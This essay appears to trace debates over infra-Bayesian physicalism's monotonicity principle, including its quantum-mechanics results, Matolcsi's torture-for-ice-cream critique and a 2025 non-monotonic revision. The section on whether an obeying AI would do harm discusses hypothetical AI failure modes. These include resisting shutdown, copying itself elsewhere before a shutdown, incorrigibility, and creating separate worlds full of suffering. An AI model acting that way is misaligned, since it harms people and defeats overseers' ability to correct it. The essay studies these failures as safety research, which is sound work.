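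Kosoy described a preliminary version to Filan in 2022. In it, every observable (a quantity that someone could measure) has a value, and the probabilities for each observable taken separately follow the Born rule. It leaves the correlations between observables to Knightian uncertainty, because quantum mechanics doesn't specify joint values for quantities that can't be measured together. For an agent with a monotone loss, the worst case is then the one with the least computation. She believed this would reproduce the usual predictions with a single world and, outside bizarre experiments on oneself, a single copy of each observer.

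Yegreg, a researcher whom Kosoy mentored, worked the idea out in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and found that the single-copy claim fails. Suppose an agent measures a quantum coin that comes up heads or tails with equal probability, and then takes one of two actions. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that no copy of the agent sees heads is 0.5. Under the physicalist account, it is at most 1 − √3/2, or about 0.13. The same limit applies to tails, so the universe runs both copies with a probability of at least 0.73. The post therefore calls the result a form of many-worlds. The single-copy claim might still hold in the limit of very many available actions, but it would be odd for the number of worlds to depend on how many actions an agent has.

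If an outcome has Copenhagen probability p, the highest physicalist probability that no copy sees it lies between 1 − √(2p − p²) and 1 − p.

| Copenhagen probability of the outcome | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

Very unlikely outcomes probably have no observer, and very likely ones almost certainly have one. The theory recovers ordinary statistics in this way. An agent that repeats an experiment many times can expect results close to the Born rule's predictions, because sequences that differ greatly from them are very improbable.

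The coin example also depends heavily on Φ. If the physical states include only the contents of the agent's memory, the physicalist figure for heads is 0.5, the same as the Copenhagen figure. It drops to 0.13 when Φ includes every observable of the agent and its environment together. If the agent's loss is 0 when it sees heads and 1 when it sees tails, this change in Φ also lowers its expected loss under the best-off rule from 0.5 to 0.13, although the coin is the same and the agent has no new way of influencing it.

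In the comments below the post, someone asked whether one could give an infra-Bayesian version of any precise interpretation of quantum mechanics. Yegreg replied that one could choose a set of worlds, weight each by its quantum probability, and minimise expected loss. But the agent would have to choose both the worlds and the vocabulary for describing them, and the expected loss would depend on those choices. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is supposed to avoid this by expressing losses in terms of computations, which mean the same in every description.

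The coin example shows that it avoids only part of the problem. The loss function keeps its meaning when Φ changes, but the expected loss changes. Yegreg fixes the value by including all observables at once, which is at least not arbitrary, since it privileges none of them. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, by comparison, gives particle positions a special status. But if physics turned out to have a deeper layer, a finer Φ could lower the expected loss again.

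Often the difference doesn't affect what the agent should do. If the agent can always get from any observable state of its environment to any other, the lowest average loss per step it can achieve in the long run is the same under both interpretations. The difference remains when the first observation is irreversible, as when a single quantum coin flip decides the rest of the agent's life. The physicalist agent is then more optimistic because it gives more weight to the branches that turn out well. This comes partly from the best-off rule, which the theory permits but doesn't require.

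The account has an advantage in a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the friend believes that her measurement collapsed the state, she and Wigner can expect different results from his measurement. In the version that Yegreg analyses, this leads her to choose the wrong action when she wants to influence what Wigner sees, while a physicalist friend chooses the right one. Kosoy later cited the case as evidence that physicalist agents keep consistent expectations where the Copenhagen interpretation gives contradictory ones, though nobody had proved this in general. The case is the closest anyone has come to the agreement theorem Kosoy wanted.

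Kosoy considered the quantum results a success, at least to a first approximation, and said she hadn't been sure the idea would work. But Yegreg's model leaves out the part of the theory that critics of computationalism doubt most. It divides the universe into an agent and an environment from the start, and its only programs are the agent's decisions. It also assumes how those decisions affect the physical world, whereas a full physicalist hypothesis would have to explain how an agent with that code came to exist.

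## 2023: is worst-case reasoning itself the cause?

David Matolcsi argued that the monotonicity principle follows from infra-Bayesianism even without physicalism, given one fairly common assumption about copies. Giving up the idea that only computations matter would therefore not remove the principle, which in his view counts against worst-case reasoning in general. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of writing on the theory on the discussion forum LessWrong, dates his essay to 26 April 2023, two months after his mostly critical review of the whole theory.

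### Torture for an ice cream

Matolcsi pictures the worst case as the work of a deity called Murphy, who wants the agent to do as badly as possible but has to obey certain laws. The agent doesn't know these laws at first. When it sees that some things go less badly than they could, it infers laws that prevent Murphy from making them worse.

This agent is less paranoid than it sounds. One commenter worried that it would do horrible things because anything would be better than what it expected. But if the chair in the room isn't broken, some law presumably keeps it intact, and the agent gains nothing by breaking it. The agent can similarly learn a law that limits its chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, and plan accordingly.

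Murphy is dangerous only where the agent has no law to rely on. In Matolcsi's example, an agent that knows nothing about the inside of quarks has to plan as if quarks were full of copies of every possible kind of suffering and contained nothing good.

The assumption about copies is that torturing n perfect clones of a person in exactly the same way is less than n times as bad as torturing one. Matolcsi supports it with the case of the computer that calculates everything twice, and he applies it to flesh-and-blood clones as well as simulations. Torturing the clones after the first may add no further badness, or the total badness may grow with the logarithm or the square root of n.

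Now someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent assumes that the quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture, so one more makes almost no difference. It also assumes that they contain no copies of this child enjoying this ice cream, because that would be good. The ice cream therefore counts in full, and the agent accepts the offer.

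Matolcsi gives no figures, so the ones here are only an illustration. Let the badness of n copies of the torture be 100√n, let the ice cream be worth 1, and let Murphy be able to hide up to N copies. The worst-case losses are then

- 100√N + 1 if the agent refuses;
- 100√(N + 1) if it accepts.

With N = 10¹², the worst-case loss is 100,000,001 if the agent refuses and about 100,000,000.00005 if it accepts. The agent accepts because the extra torture adds 0.00005 to the worst-case loss, while going without the ice cream adds 1, which is 20,000 times as much.

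This is slightly weaker than the monotonicity principle. The 2021 agent would run the unwanted program for any benefit at all, but this one would refuse if the benefit were only 0.00001. The two results are the same if exact copies count only once, as they do in infra-Bayesian physicalism when the loss applies directly to the tortured person's program. In that case, if there is even one hidden copy, the visible one adds no further loss.

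### How the badness has to grow

The next table compares four rules for counting copies. Under each of them, the first torture has a badness of 100.

| Badness of n copies | Cost of one more after 100 hidden copies | Cost of one more after 10¹² hidden copies | Hidden copies needed before the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for any number | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 · log₂(n + 1) | 1.4 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 143 |
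| 100√n | 5.0 | 0.00005 | 2,500 |
| 100n | 100 | 100 | it never accepts |

Matolcsi's condition that the badness grow more slowly than n isn't quite enough. Suppose the badness is 100√n, with the square root rounded down to a whole number. This grows more slowly than n, but it rises in steps of 100, one at each perfect square. If Murphy can hide up to 10¹² − 1 copies, the agent's torture brings the number to 10¹² and adds the full 100 to the badness, so the agent refuses. Slow growth only guarantees that the average copy matters less and less, while the argument requires that the next copy matter less than an ice cream. All of Matolcsi's examples meet this stronger condition, so the gap is easy to repair.

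Matolcsi accepts that counting every copy in full, as in the last row, would solve the problem, though infra-Bayesian physicalism would need reworking because it relies so heavily on counting copies once. He still thinks a decision theory should be able to accommodate people who discount copies, as most of the people he asked did.

Discounting copies has odd effects even without Murphy. A commenter pointed out that an agent that discounts copies and has a large universe to fill would create the best possible lives first, then less and less good ones as it ran out of sufficiently different good lives. An agent that counted copies in full would repeat the best life everywhere. The commenter compared the varied universe to the one God creates in the novel *Unsong*, where it is the answer to the problem of evil. Matolcsi replied that he preferred variety to endless copies of the same life, but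 admitted that some people might then suffer so that others could have new kinds of good experience.

### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy answered that infra-Bayesianism implies the principle only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty is wide enough for anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes this assumption so that finer descriptions of the world can only narrow the agent's beliefs. She conjectured that this property matters for learning, but added that nobody yet knows whether it is necessary.

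The illustrative numbers support her. If the known laws allow at most 100 hidden copies, refusing has a worst-case loss of 1,001 and accepting about 1,005, so the agent refuses, even though it still assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed and still discounts copies. It accepts only when Murphy can hide 2,500 copies.

Limiting the total number of hidden lives Murphy can create protects the agent even better than limiting the copies of one torture. Suppose the limit is 10¹² lives. Murphy does the most damage by making every hidden torture different, because a different one adds 100 to the loss, whereas a second copy of the same one adds only 41. Forty yes-or-no details are enough to distinguish more than 10¹² tortures, so Murphy can fill the whole space without using the torture that the agent is considering. That torture would then add the full 100 to the loss. To make the agent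 accept, Murphy would need room for about 2,500 copies of *every* possible torture, so the argument needs uncertainty about as wide as Kosoy said.

The agent doesn't have to be sure of such a limit. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over its hypotheses. Suppose it has two, one that allows no hidden copies and one that allows 10¹². Accepting is worse than refusing by 99 under the first hypothesis, and better by just under 1 under the second. The agent therefore refuses if the first hypothesis has a weight of at least 1%.

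No prior can do this in the 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, because Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform adds the possibility of hidden computation to every hypothesis.

For the argument to work, Matolcsi's agent must also care about things it will never observe, which an agent in basic infra-Bayesianism doesn't do. In the basic theory, the loss depends on the agent's own actions and observations, so copies inside quarks that it never observes don't count, however many there are. Caring about the unobserved is reasonable, since most people care about suffering they will never witness, and it doesn't require believing that only computations matter. But it means that the argument depends on concern for the unobserved, a discount for copies and almost unlimited room for hidden suffering, as well as on worst-case reasoning.

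### What remains of the complaint

Kosoy's reply shows that an infra-Bayesian agent can refuse the trade, but it doesn't explain where the agent would get the belief that makes it refuse. No experiment the agent has done shows that quarks are empty. If two hypotheses differ only about something unobservable, observation can't favour either of them, so whoever chose the prior determines their relative weights.

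The theory's main attraction is that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. Kosoy's example gives a rule for the even-numbered bits and leaves the odd ones open. That is harmless if nothing the agent cares about depends on the odd bits. If something does, the agent assumes the worst about everything the hypothesis leaves open. The designer can fill the gaps by hand, but then has to specify the kind of detail that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

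Matolcsi's deeper complaint is that the agent treats good and bad differently. Every theory that tries to add up value has trouble if the universe is infinite, and he says he is still confused about the subject. But ordinarily he would expect a big universe to contain many tortures and many ice creams, and would have no reason to think there are more tortures. The effect of this is easy to calculate if ice creams are discounted in the same way as tortures, so that n copies of either count √n times as much as one.

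| Assumption about the unobserved world | Cost of one more torture | Value of one more ice cream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² tortures, no ice creams | 0.00005 | 1 | accept |
| 10¹² tortures, 10¹² ice creams | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 | refuse |
| No tortures, no ice creams | 100 | 1 | refuse |

The agent that expects equal numbers refuses because both values shrink by the same factor, which leaves the torture a hundred times as important as the ice cream. This agent also accepts if it discounts tortures but not ice creams, because the ice cream is then worth 1 again. Only the pessimist accepts while applying the same discount to both, so the asymmetry is real and Kosoy's reply doesn't remove it. The reply does show how wide the uncertainty has to be before the asymmetry makes the pessimist accept.

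The usual defence of pessimism is that it guarantees a limit on losses. Accepting the trade limits the agent's loss to 100,000,000.00005, while refusing allows a loss of 100,000,001. But nearly all of both figures comes from hidden tortures that the agent can't affect. If the quarks are empty, the agent loses 100 by accepting and 1 by refusing. It therefore risks losing an extra 99 in a world that most people would consider likely, in order to save less than 1 in a world that almost nobody believes in.

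Other cautious rules avoid this. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage discussed a rule that minimises the greatest possible regret, meaning the difference between the loss an agent gets and the lowest loss it could have had in the same world. The greatest regret is 99 for accepting and just under 1 for refusing, so an agent that follows this rule refuses, even with 10¹² possible hidden copies. The rule has a well-known defect, since adding an option nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others. But it shows that wide uncertainty leads to the torture only if the agent also judges each option by its highest total loss. Matolcsi is right to that extent, and infra-Bayesianism would need new foundations to use a different rule.

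A less drastic response is to keep worst-case reasoning and change the utility function. Two weeks after Matolcsi's essay, Roger Dearnaley asked in *Is Infra-Bayesianism applicable to Value Learning* (2023) whether an infra-Bayesian AI could learn what people value. One reply was that the utility function that leads an agent to act well depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the agent reasons partly from the worst case, the right utility function may look strange to people.

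The monotonicity principle leaves some room for this, because it restricts how the loss depends on which programs run but not how it depends on their outputs, and the agent's own decision is one of those outputs. A monotone loss can therefore add 100 whenever the agent's code outputs "accept" in response to the offer. If this is the agent's first decision, it will refuse, since hidden computations don't change what its code outputs. But it refuses only because the act is prohibited, and the tortured person's existence still doesn't count as a harm. The person who gave the reply also said that if the numbers don't make sense to people, it is harder for them to inspect and correct what an AI has learned about their values.

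### Meso-Bayesianism

A commenter on Matolcsi's essay proposed changing Murphy instead. The commenter valued infra-Bayesian pessimism less for its guarantees than as a summary of three facts about acting under uncertainty:

- An agent with a wrong model of the world makes mistakes, and these usually make the result worse.
- An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that it has overestimated. (This is the optimizer's curse.)
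- Most everyday surroundings are already well arranged, so a random change is likely to do harm. Almost any random change to a human body or a city makes it worse.

On this view Murphy stands for entropy, the tendency of things to become disordered. Enough meteorites will turn any landscape into a wasteland, which is worth very little. But some situations are worse than a wasteland, and disorder improves them. Someone who guesses at random on a five-option multiple-choice test scores 20% on average, so a student who reliably picks wrong answers would benefit from some randomness. Meteorites that fall on an abandoned minefield destroy some of the mines. In a world that a powerful enemy had designed to maximise suffering, random disruption would probably help. The commenter thought that infra-Bayesianism leads to exactly the wrong intuitions about such situations, and that this could make it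 dangerous as a basis for an AI's decisions.

That overstates the problem, because an infra-Bayesian agent can learn that meteorites set off mines just as it learns that chairs stay intact. Its pessimism applies only to effects that its laws leave open. But in a very bad situation, it doesn't expect unknown disturbances in general to help, and the commenter argues that it should.

The commenter called the proposed replacement "Meso-Bayesianism". It sets the utility of a completely randomized world to zero, and Murphy pushes utility towards zero from either side. Good situations still tend to decay, but hellish ones do too, so anyone who wants to build a hell also has to fight Murphy.

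This gives the right answer about the ice cream if Murphy acts on each part of the world separately. A random arrangement of whatever is inside quarks presumably simulates nobody, so the agent expects no hidden tortures. The new torture counts for -100 and the ice cream for +1, so the agent refuses. It does so for the reason most people would give, that there is no particular cause for quarks to be full of suffering.

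In the commenter's actual wording, however, Murphy minimises the absolute value of the utility, which suggests a single total for the whole world. If the agent accepts the trade, the visible total is −99, and Murphy can bring it to zero by hiding enough happiness in the quarks. Murphy can also keep the total at zero if the agent refuses. With uncertainty as wide as that of infra-Bayesian physicalism, every option is worth zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

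Narrower uncertainty also causes problems. If the laws confine an option's expected utility to a range, an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates the option by the lowest value in the range, while a Meso-Bayesian agent, on this reading, uses the value closest to zero.

| Range of expected utility | Infra-Bayesian value | Meso-Bayesian value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 2 | 2 |
| −6 to −2 | −6 | −2 |
| −100 to −2 | −100 | −2 |
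| −1,000 to 1 | −1,000 | 0 |
| −1 to 1,000 | −1 | 0 |

The Meso-Bayesian agent is cautious about gains but reckless about losses. It would choose the option in the third row, which could lose 100, over a certain loss of 3. It is also indifferent between the last two rows, which hardly anyone would be. Splitting the world into parts avoids the cancellation between visible torture and hidden joy, but within each part the agent would still assume the best whenever every option was bad.

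Another difficulty is choosing the zero point. In ordinary expected utility, the location of zero doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the choice unchanged. For a Meso-Bayesian agent, it determines whether the agent is cautious or reckless, and it depends on what is randomized. Choosing randomly among five answers gives an average score of 20%, but choosing randomly between "right" and "wrong" gives 50%. For a gas or a landscape, thermal equilibrium may be a natural zero point. But if an agent's hypotheses use different sets of physical states, each set could imply a different zero, and the agent's values would again depend on how it described the world.

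The commenter offered no theorems and admitted to not knowing enough pure mathematics to say how the change would affect the existing proofs. The change would undo at least one of the main results, that an infra-Bayesian agent that can learn its hypotheses will, in the long run, do at least as well as the true hypothesis guarantees. An agent that assumes the best about bad options loses this guarantee. More information can also lower its estimate of what it will get. If it learns that the range in the second row is really −6 to −4, the option's Meso-Bayesian value falls from −2 to −4, while the infra-Bayesian value stays at −6.

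## 2021 to 2025: would an AI that obeys the principle do harm?

An AI with a flawed theory of value could still behave well if the situations that expose the flaw almost never arise. Kosoy and Appel suggested in 2021 that this might be true of the monotonicity principle. The question mattered in practice because Kosoy's 2022 proposal for a safe AI, PreDCA, relies on IBP. The AI uses IBP to find the people who could have prevented its existence, infers their utility functions, and acts on them. Kosoy kept the proposal in her 2023 research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, under the name Physicalist Superimitation.

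### The toy model

Kosoy and Appel imagined an AI that has somehow learned its user's loss function. As in the glider example, this is a loss on complete histories of a world with fixed rules. The AI acts on the monotone version, in which only the best history that the universe runs counts, and the AI fills in any missing part in the worst way. (They saw one advantage for safety in this approach. A loss on computations doesn't depend on an agent's particular actions and observations, so it is easier to transfer from a person to a machine.)

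They expected the result to be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios, with two exceptions. The AI might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, or it might create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. They thought the first exception was unlikely to matter, because if those are the only options, something has already gone terribly wrong. An AI also usually seems to have no incentive to create disconnected worlds.

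Kosoy and Appel added that they could easily have overlooked other failures. They also thought the problems might be milder for an AI that imitates people instead of learning their loss function.

### Destruction or something worse

Suppose the user assigns a loss of 0 to a good future, 10 to the end of the world, 90 to a miserable future, and 100 to the worst possible history. The user would then rather see the world end than become miserable. The AI can't use the loss of 10, because it has to treat a missing history as the worst possible one.

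| Outcome | User's loss | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 0 | 0 |
| Miserable future | 90 | 90 |
| Destruction of everything | 10 | 100 |

The AI can go wrong even when a good future is available. Suppose it has two plans, each with a 95% chance of leading to a good future. The first has a 5% risk of destroying everything, and the second has a 5% risk of making the future miserable. The first plan's expected loss is 0.5 for the user but 5 for the AI, while the second plan's is 4.5 for both. The AI therefore picks the second plan, even though the user's expected loss is nine times as high.

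Both plans in this example will probably succeed, so nothing has gone terribly wrong. Kosoy and Appel's defence covers a forced choice between two disasters, but an ambitious project could carry some risk of either disaster.

How often the error occurs depends on what counts as destruction. If everyone on Earth dies, the universe still runs the physics of the empty planet. A loss defined on physical histories, like the one in the toy model, can give that history whatever value the user wants, including 10. But Kosoy and Appel suggested that human preferences might rest on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. If the loss applies only to histories of people, an empty planet may have none, and the AI would have to treat human extinction as the worst possible outcome.

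### Worlds that never meet

The best-off rule gives an AI a reason to create another world unless it can reliably make its user's world as good as possible.

Suppose the user's world has a loss of 40, which the AI could reduce to 10 with great effort. The AI could instead build a computer and simulate a small, well-ordered world with a loss of 0. Under the theory, a simulated world counts as much as any other and only the best history matters, so the AI's loss falls to 0 and it has no further reason to help its user. This doesn't work if the user's loss depends on something the simulation can't provide, such as a very large population. But for many losses, simulating a new world would be easier than improving the existing one.

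Uncertainty has a similar effect. If each new world is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 90, creating one gives an expected loss of 45. Creating ten independent worlds reduces the expected loss to about 0.09, because only one of them needs to have a loss of 0. On average, though, five of the ten will be miserable. An AI that tested its plans by simulating people in detail would also create a world with every bad plan it tried, without increasing its loss.

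Under a rule that gives credit for every world, the AI would still care about its user's world. But it would also gain by creating more worlds with a loss of 90, because each is better than the worst possible world by 10.

Kosoy and Appel themselves mentioned one incentive in a footnote. An AI with several users might compromise between their preferences by building each of them a separate world. This could be much worse than the AI thinks if, for example, Alice's world contains things that Bob considers atrocities.

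Suppose Alice and Bob would each have a loss of 30 in a shared world and a loss of 0 in a world of their own, but Alice's world has a loss of 100 for Bob. If the AI adds up its users' losses, the total is 60 for the shared world and 0 for the separate worlds, because the AI counts only the better world for each user. Bob may care about both worlds and prefer the shared one, but his objection to Alice's world doesn't affect the result.

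An AI built on PreDCA could well face this problem. In the original proposal, the AI combines the utility functions of all the people it identifies, although Kosoy later suggested a way to pick out the actual user. A designer could forbid the AI from creating separate worlds, but would then have to distinguish a separate world from an ordinary simulation, and the theory treats the two as the same.

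### Resistance to shutdown

Kosoy and Appel also remarked that the principle makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. Such an agent has to treat a permanent shutdown as at least as bad as the worst way its life could continue.

Suppose the rest of an agent's life could have a loss of anything from 0 to 10, and the agent expects 3. Shutdown then has a loss of at least 10, so the agent would accept an extra loss of almost 7 to avoid it. The designer of a cartesian agent could make it indifferent by assigning a loss of 3 to the blank observations after shutdown, but the designer of a monotone agent can't do this. Offering a reward doesn't help either, because the agent can't experience anything after the shutdown, and a reward given beforehand doesn't make the shutdown less bad.

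A pause, like sleep, doesn't harm the agent if its history later resumes. For the same reason, shutting down one machine doesn't harm the agent if another machine continues its history. A selfish agent that expects a shutdown therefore has a reason to copy itself elsewhere first.

An AI that acts on its user's loss isn't selfish in this sense, and its own shutdown matters to it only through the effects on the user's world. But Kosoy listed "inherent incorrigibility" among the weaknesses of PreDCA. Once the AI is confident it has identified the right people and their values, it defers to them only as far as those values require. She doubted that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, was defined precisely enough to be a solvable problem, and suggested that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger.

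Any AI that maximises a learned utility function could have this weakness, so it doesn't come from monotonicity. But monotonicity makes it worse when users want to stop the AI because it is creating miserable people in a separate world. The AI's version of the users' values doesn't count those people's existence as a harm, so it gives the AI no reason to stop.

### When suffering takes up room

Kosoy appealed to a finite universe to explain human values, and the same idea can serve as a safety argument. An AI with limited room would avoid creating a region of hell because it could use that space for a region of heaven. In his 2023 critical review, Matolcsi called this the best solution he had heard but did not find it convincing enough.

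Suppose the AI could run a program that contains suffering. Let

- b be the value of anything good that comes with the suffering;
- v be the value of the best other use of the same resources;
- s be how bad the suffering is for the user.

The AI runs the program if b > v, but the user would want it to do so only if b > v + s. The defence works when v > b. In the table, a happy life is worth 1 and the suffering has a badness of 100.

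| Situation | b | v | Net value for the AI | Net value for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources, no benefit | 0 | 1 | −1 | −101 |
| Scarce resources, small benefit | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 | −100.99 |
| Spare resources, small benefit | 0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | −99.99 |
| Scarce resources, suffering makes room for three more happy lives | 3 | 1 | +2 | −98 |

The defence works in the first two rows. It fails in the third because the suffering displaces nothing, and in the fourth because the suffering leads to gains that make up for what it displaces.

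Under the best-off rule, the AI has spare resources almost at once. Once the best attainable world is running, nothing else can lower the loss, so v is zero for everything that world doesn't need. The opportunity-cost defence therefore works only if the loss adds up the value of different lives or worlds. But that kind of loss gives the AI an incentive to create extra worlds, so the defence can't be combined with Kosoy and Appel's argument that the AI has no such incentive.

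The AI can also end up with spare resources under a loss that adds up lives. Exact copies count only once, as Kosoy told Filan, so repeating the best life adds nothing. If every small variation counts as a new life with full value, the AI is unlikely to run out of good lives to create. But if similar lives add less and less value, v keeps falling. For example, if the nth variation on a good life is worth 1/n, v is about 0.001 after a thousand variations, so a benefit of 0.01 is enough to justify the suffering.

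Matolcsi imagined an AI that obeys the principle and has already simulated most ordinary pleasures, but not the joy of rescuing someone from a torture chamber or the Marquis de Sade's pleasure in torturing people. By the AI's values, these are new and valuable experiences, and the victim's suffering subtracts nothing from their value.

He considered treating the whole episode as a single computation with a value of zero, but doubted that anyone could anticipate all such cases. The monotonicity principle also complicates this solution, because a universe that runs the whole episode also runs the rescuer's part, so the episode must count for at least as much as that part alone. The designer could value the episode at zero only by also giving the rescuer's joy no value, even when the victim is an actor. The AI could get the same joy without the suffering by using an actor, but it would have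 no reason to do so unless the actor took fewer resources.

His other example concerns suffering that leads to more happiness later, as in the last row of the table. He wrote that an IBP agent would have no objection to putting the population of Earth in horrible labour camps if this slightly sped up the building of self-replicating space probes. The probes would then reach a larger part of the universe, which the agent could fill with happy computations billions of years later.

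This claim isn't true of every monotone agent. The camps would replace the lives that people would otherwise have had, and the principle lets an agent rank the history with the camps above or below the one without them. If the user's loss applies to the whole history of the world, as in the toy model, the loss from the camps can be so high that no number of probes would justify them.

Matolcsi's example does apply to an AI that adds up separate lives, none of which can count as less than zero. The most it can lose by building the camps is the value of about eight billion good lives, so it accepts if the probes make room for more than eight billion new ones. If a good life is worth 1, an ordinary total utilitarian who valued each life in the camps at −100 would also accept, but only for more than 808 billion new lives. The principle therefore reduces the number of new lives required by a factor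 of about a hundred, but both would make the trade because they add up lives in a very large universe.

### A sovereign AI

Matolcsi wrote that he would rather have a paperclip maximizer that kills everyone than an agent that can't conceive of anything worse than non-existence. This was also why he did not look closely at Physicalist Superimitation, which, as he understood it, would make an IBP agent the sovereign of the universe, free to pursue what it takes to be human values on its own judgment.

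Kosoy replied to his later essay that she was pointing out directions for research, not calling for anyone to build a sovereign AI immediately on the first philosophical assumptions that came to her mind. She said the research might eventually justify enough confidence in such assumptions to make a sovereign AI reasonable, though people were not close to that level of confidence. She added that the research would probably teach them a lot even if they never reached it.

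Matolcsi doubted that they ever would. As he understood her plan, mathematical guarantees would ensure that the AI behaved acceptably even in situations nobody had thought of. But in a companion to his review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, he called the general guarantees that researchers could then prove for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak". He preferred an AI with short-term, local goals, which would tell people about a strange discovery and let them decide what to do.

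## 2025 and 2026: a version without the principle, and its price

On 2 April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which revises the theory so that it no longer implies the monotonicity principle. He credits Kosoy with all the mathematics, and she had already outlined the change in a short note. Agents in the revised theory still care only about computations and still plan for the worst case, but the range of beliefs they can hold about which programs run is different.

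### Beliefs about what runs

In the 2021 theory, an agent starts with a belief about outputs and physical states, and the manifest facts α appear only when it applies the bridge transform. Ogren first settles which beliefs about the pairs (y, α) make sense at all. He calls an ultracontribution on these pairs a computationalist hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

1. It puts weight only on pairs in which y belongs to α.
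2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, it contains the contribution that results from replacing y by s(y) in every pair and deleting the weight on pairs in which s(y) lies outside α.

Condition 2 is the substitution test without any physical states. It means an agent can't be sure of a result that nothing computes. Ogren's example is 7 × 9. Suppose α contains one computational universe in which the product is 16 and another in which it is 42. Then nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or worked it out in their head, and no 63 objects have ever stood in a 7 by 9 grid. An agent that believes this must also accept that any answer found in α might be correct, so it can't be certain of 63.

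For the single program that outputs a digit of π as 0 or 1, the possible beliefs include these:

| Pairs that the belief allows | Meaning | Allowed in 2021? | Allowed in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, {0}) | the program runs and outputs 0 | yes | yes |
| (0, {0}) and (1, {1}) | the program runs, output unknown | yes | yes |
| all four pairs | it may or may not run | yes | yes |
| (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}) | the program does not run | no | yes |
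| (0, {0, 1}) | the output is certainly 0, but nothing computes it | no | no |

Only the fourth row matters for the monotonicity principle. Every belief that the 2021 transform produced still counts as a computationalist hypothesis, but an agent can now also be certain that a program is not running.

Kosoy reads Condition 2 as requiring, roughly, that if one program's output determines whether another program runs, the first program must run too. Suppose a machine simulates a person only if the digit of π is odd. If α contained both an odd and an even answer, the agent could swap one for the other without changing α. The digit's parity would then change without affecting whether the simulation runs, which contradicts the description of the machine. So α must determine whether the digit is odd.

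It need not settle more than that. For example, the program might output the digit itself, with the simulation running only if the digit is 7. If the digit isn't 7, α may leave open which of the other nine it is. Ogren calls this partial instantiation.

Condition 2 also implies that if a program runs, so does any logically equivalent program. If the agent is certain that two programs have the same output, their outputs must match in every element of α, so an α that fixes one output also fixes the other.

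### Building the conservative bridge transform

The agent still needs a way to get from a description of physics to a belief about α. The conservative bridge transform does this in five steps:

1. Apply the 2021 transform, which Ogren calls liberal.
2. Keep only its maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if moving any of its weight to a larger α, or adding weight to it, would take it outside the liberal belief.
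3. Apply every substitution s to these contributions, deleting weight as in Condition 2, and add the results to the set.
4. Take the closed convex hull, which adds all mixtures and the boundary.
5. Add every contribution that is nowhere larger than one already in the set.

Step 5 makes the set downward closed, but only by reducing weights. This is harmless because the proof of the monotonicity principle requires moving weight to a smaller α, which step 5 doesn't do.

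The dark screen has a single physical state whatever the program outputs. The liberal belief contains every contribution on the four pairs. Any weight on (0, {0}) can move up to (0, {0, 1}), and any weight on (1, {1}) can move up to (1, {0, 1}), so the maximal contributions put a total weight of 1 on the two pairs in which the program does not run. Substitutions and mixtures produce only more contributions on those two pairs, so the agent is certain that the program isn't running.

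If the screen displays the output, the liberal belief already excludes α = {0, 1}, and every maximal contribution has the program running. One of them puts a weight of 0.5 on output 0 and 0.5 on output 1. Replacing every y by 0 deletes the second half and leaves a contribution with a total weight of 0.5. This is no longer maximal, but Condition 2 requires it, which is why maximal contributions alone don't make up a computationalist hypothesis. (Step 5 would have restored this one anyway. Ogren includes the substitutions because the set has to be closed under them in general.)

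The lamp that comes on with probability 0.9 for output 0 and 0.2 for output 1 lies between the two screens. The 2021 transform allowed any probability from 0.7 to 1 that the program runs. In the conservative belief, every full probability distribution has it running with probability exactly 0.7. (Some maximal contributions with a total weight below 1 put a little more than 0.7 on running, so an agent that dislikes the program has a worst case slightly above 0.7.)

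Kosoy interprets the new transform as a postulate that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must. The transform is close to a repair that she and Appel considered and set aside in 2021, which took the hull of the maximal points. The main addition to that repair is the set of substitutions in step 3.

### The unwanted program again

The new belief changes the choice about the machine that can run an unwanted program together with a harmless one. The loss increases by 1 if the unwanted program runs and by 0.01 if the harmless one doesn't.

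| Choice | Worst case with the 2021 transform | Worst case with the 2025 transform |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine off | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Turn the machine on | 1 | 1 |

The agent now leaves the machine off. If the unwanted program adds a million to the loss, the loss is almost a million lower with the machine off than with it on.

Matolcsi's trade of a torture for an ice cream has the same result if the hypothesis doesn't describe the inside of quarks. The agent treats quarks as containing no tortures and no ice creams, so the torture subtracts 100, the ice cream adds 1, and the agent refuses. At least under such a hypothesis, this removes the asymmetry that bothered him, because the agent assumes that unseen good and unseen harm are both absent.

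The behaviour can return if the hypothesis includes the hidden layer. Suppose its physical states include the inside of the quarks, which may be empty or may record the unwanted program's output, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the two cases. The two cases are different physical states, so the maximal contributions include one with all its weight on the state in which the program runs, and the worst case is the same as in 2021.

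| What the hypothesis has in the quarks | Machine off | Machine on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it doesn't mention them | 0.01 | 1 | off |
| Nothing, explicitly | 0.01 | 1 | off |
| Either nothing or the unwanted program, with no probabilities | 1.01 | 1 | on |

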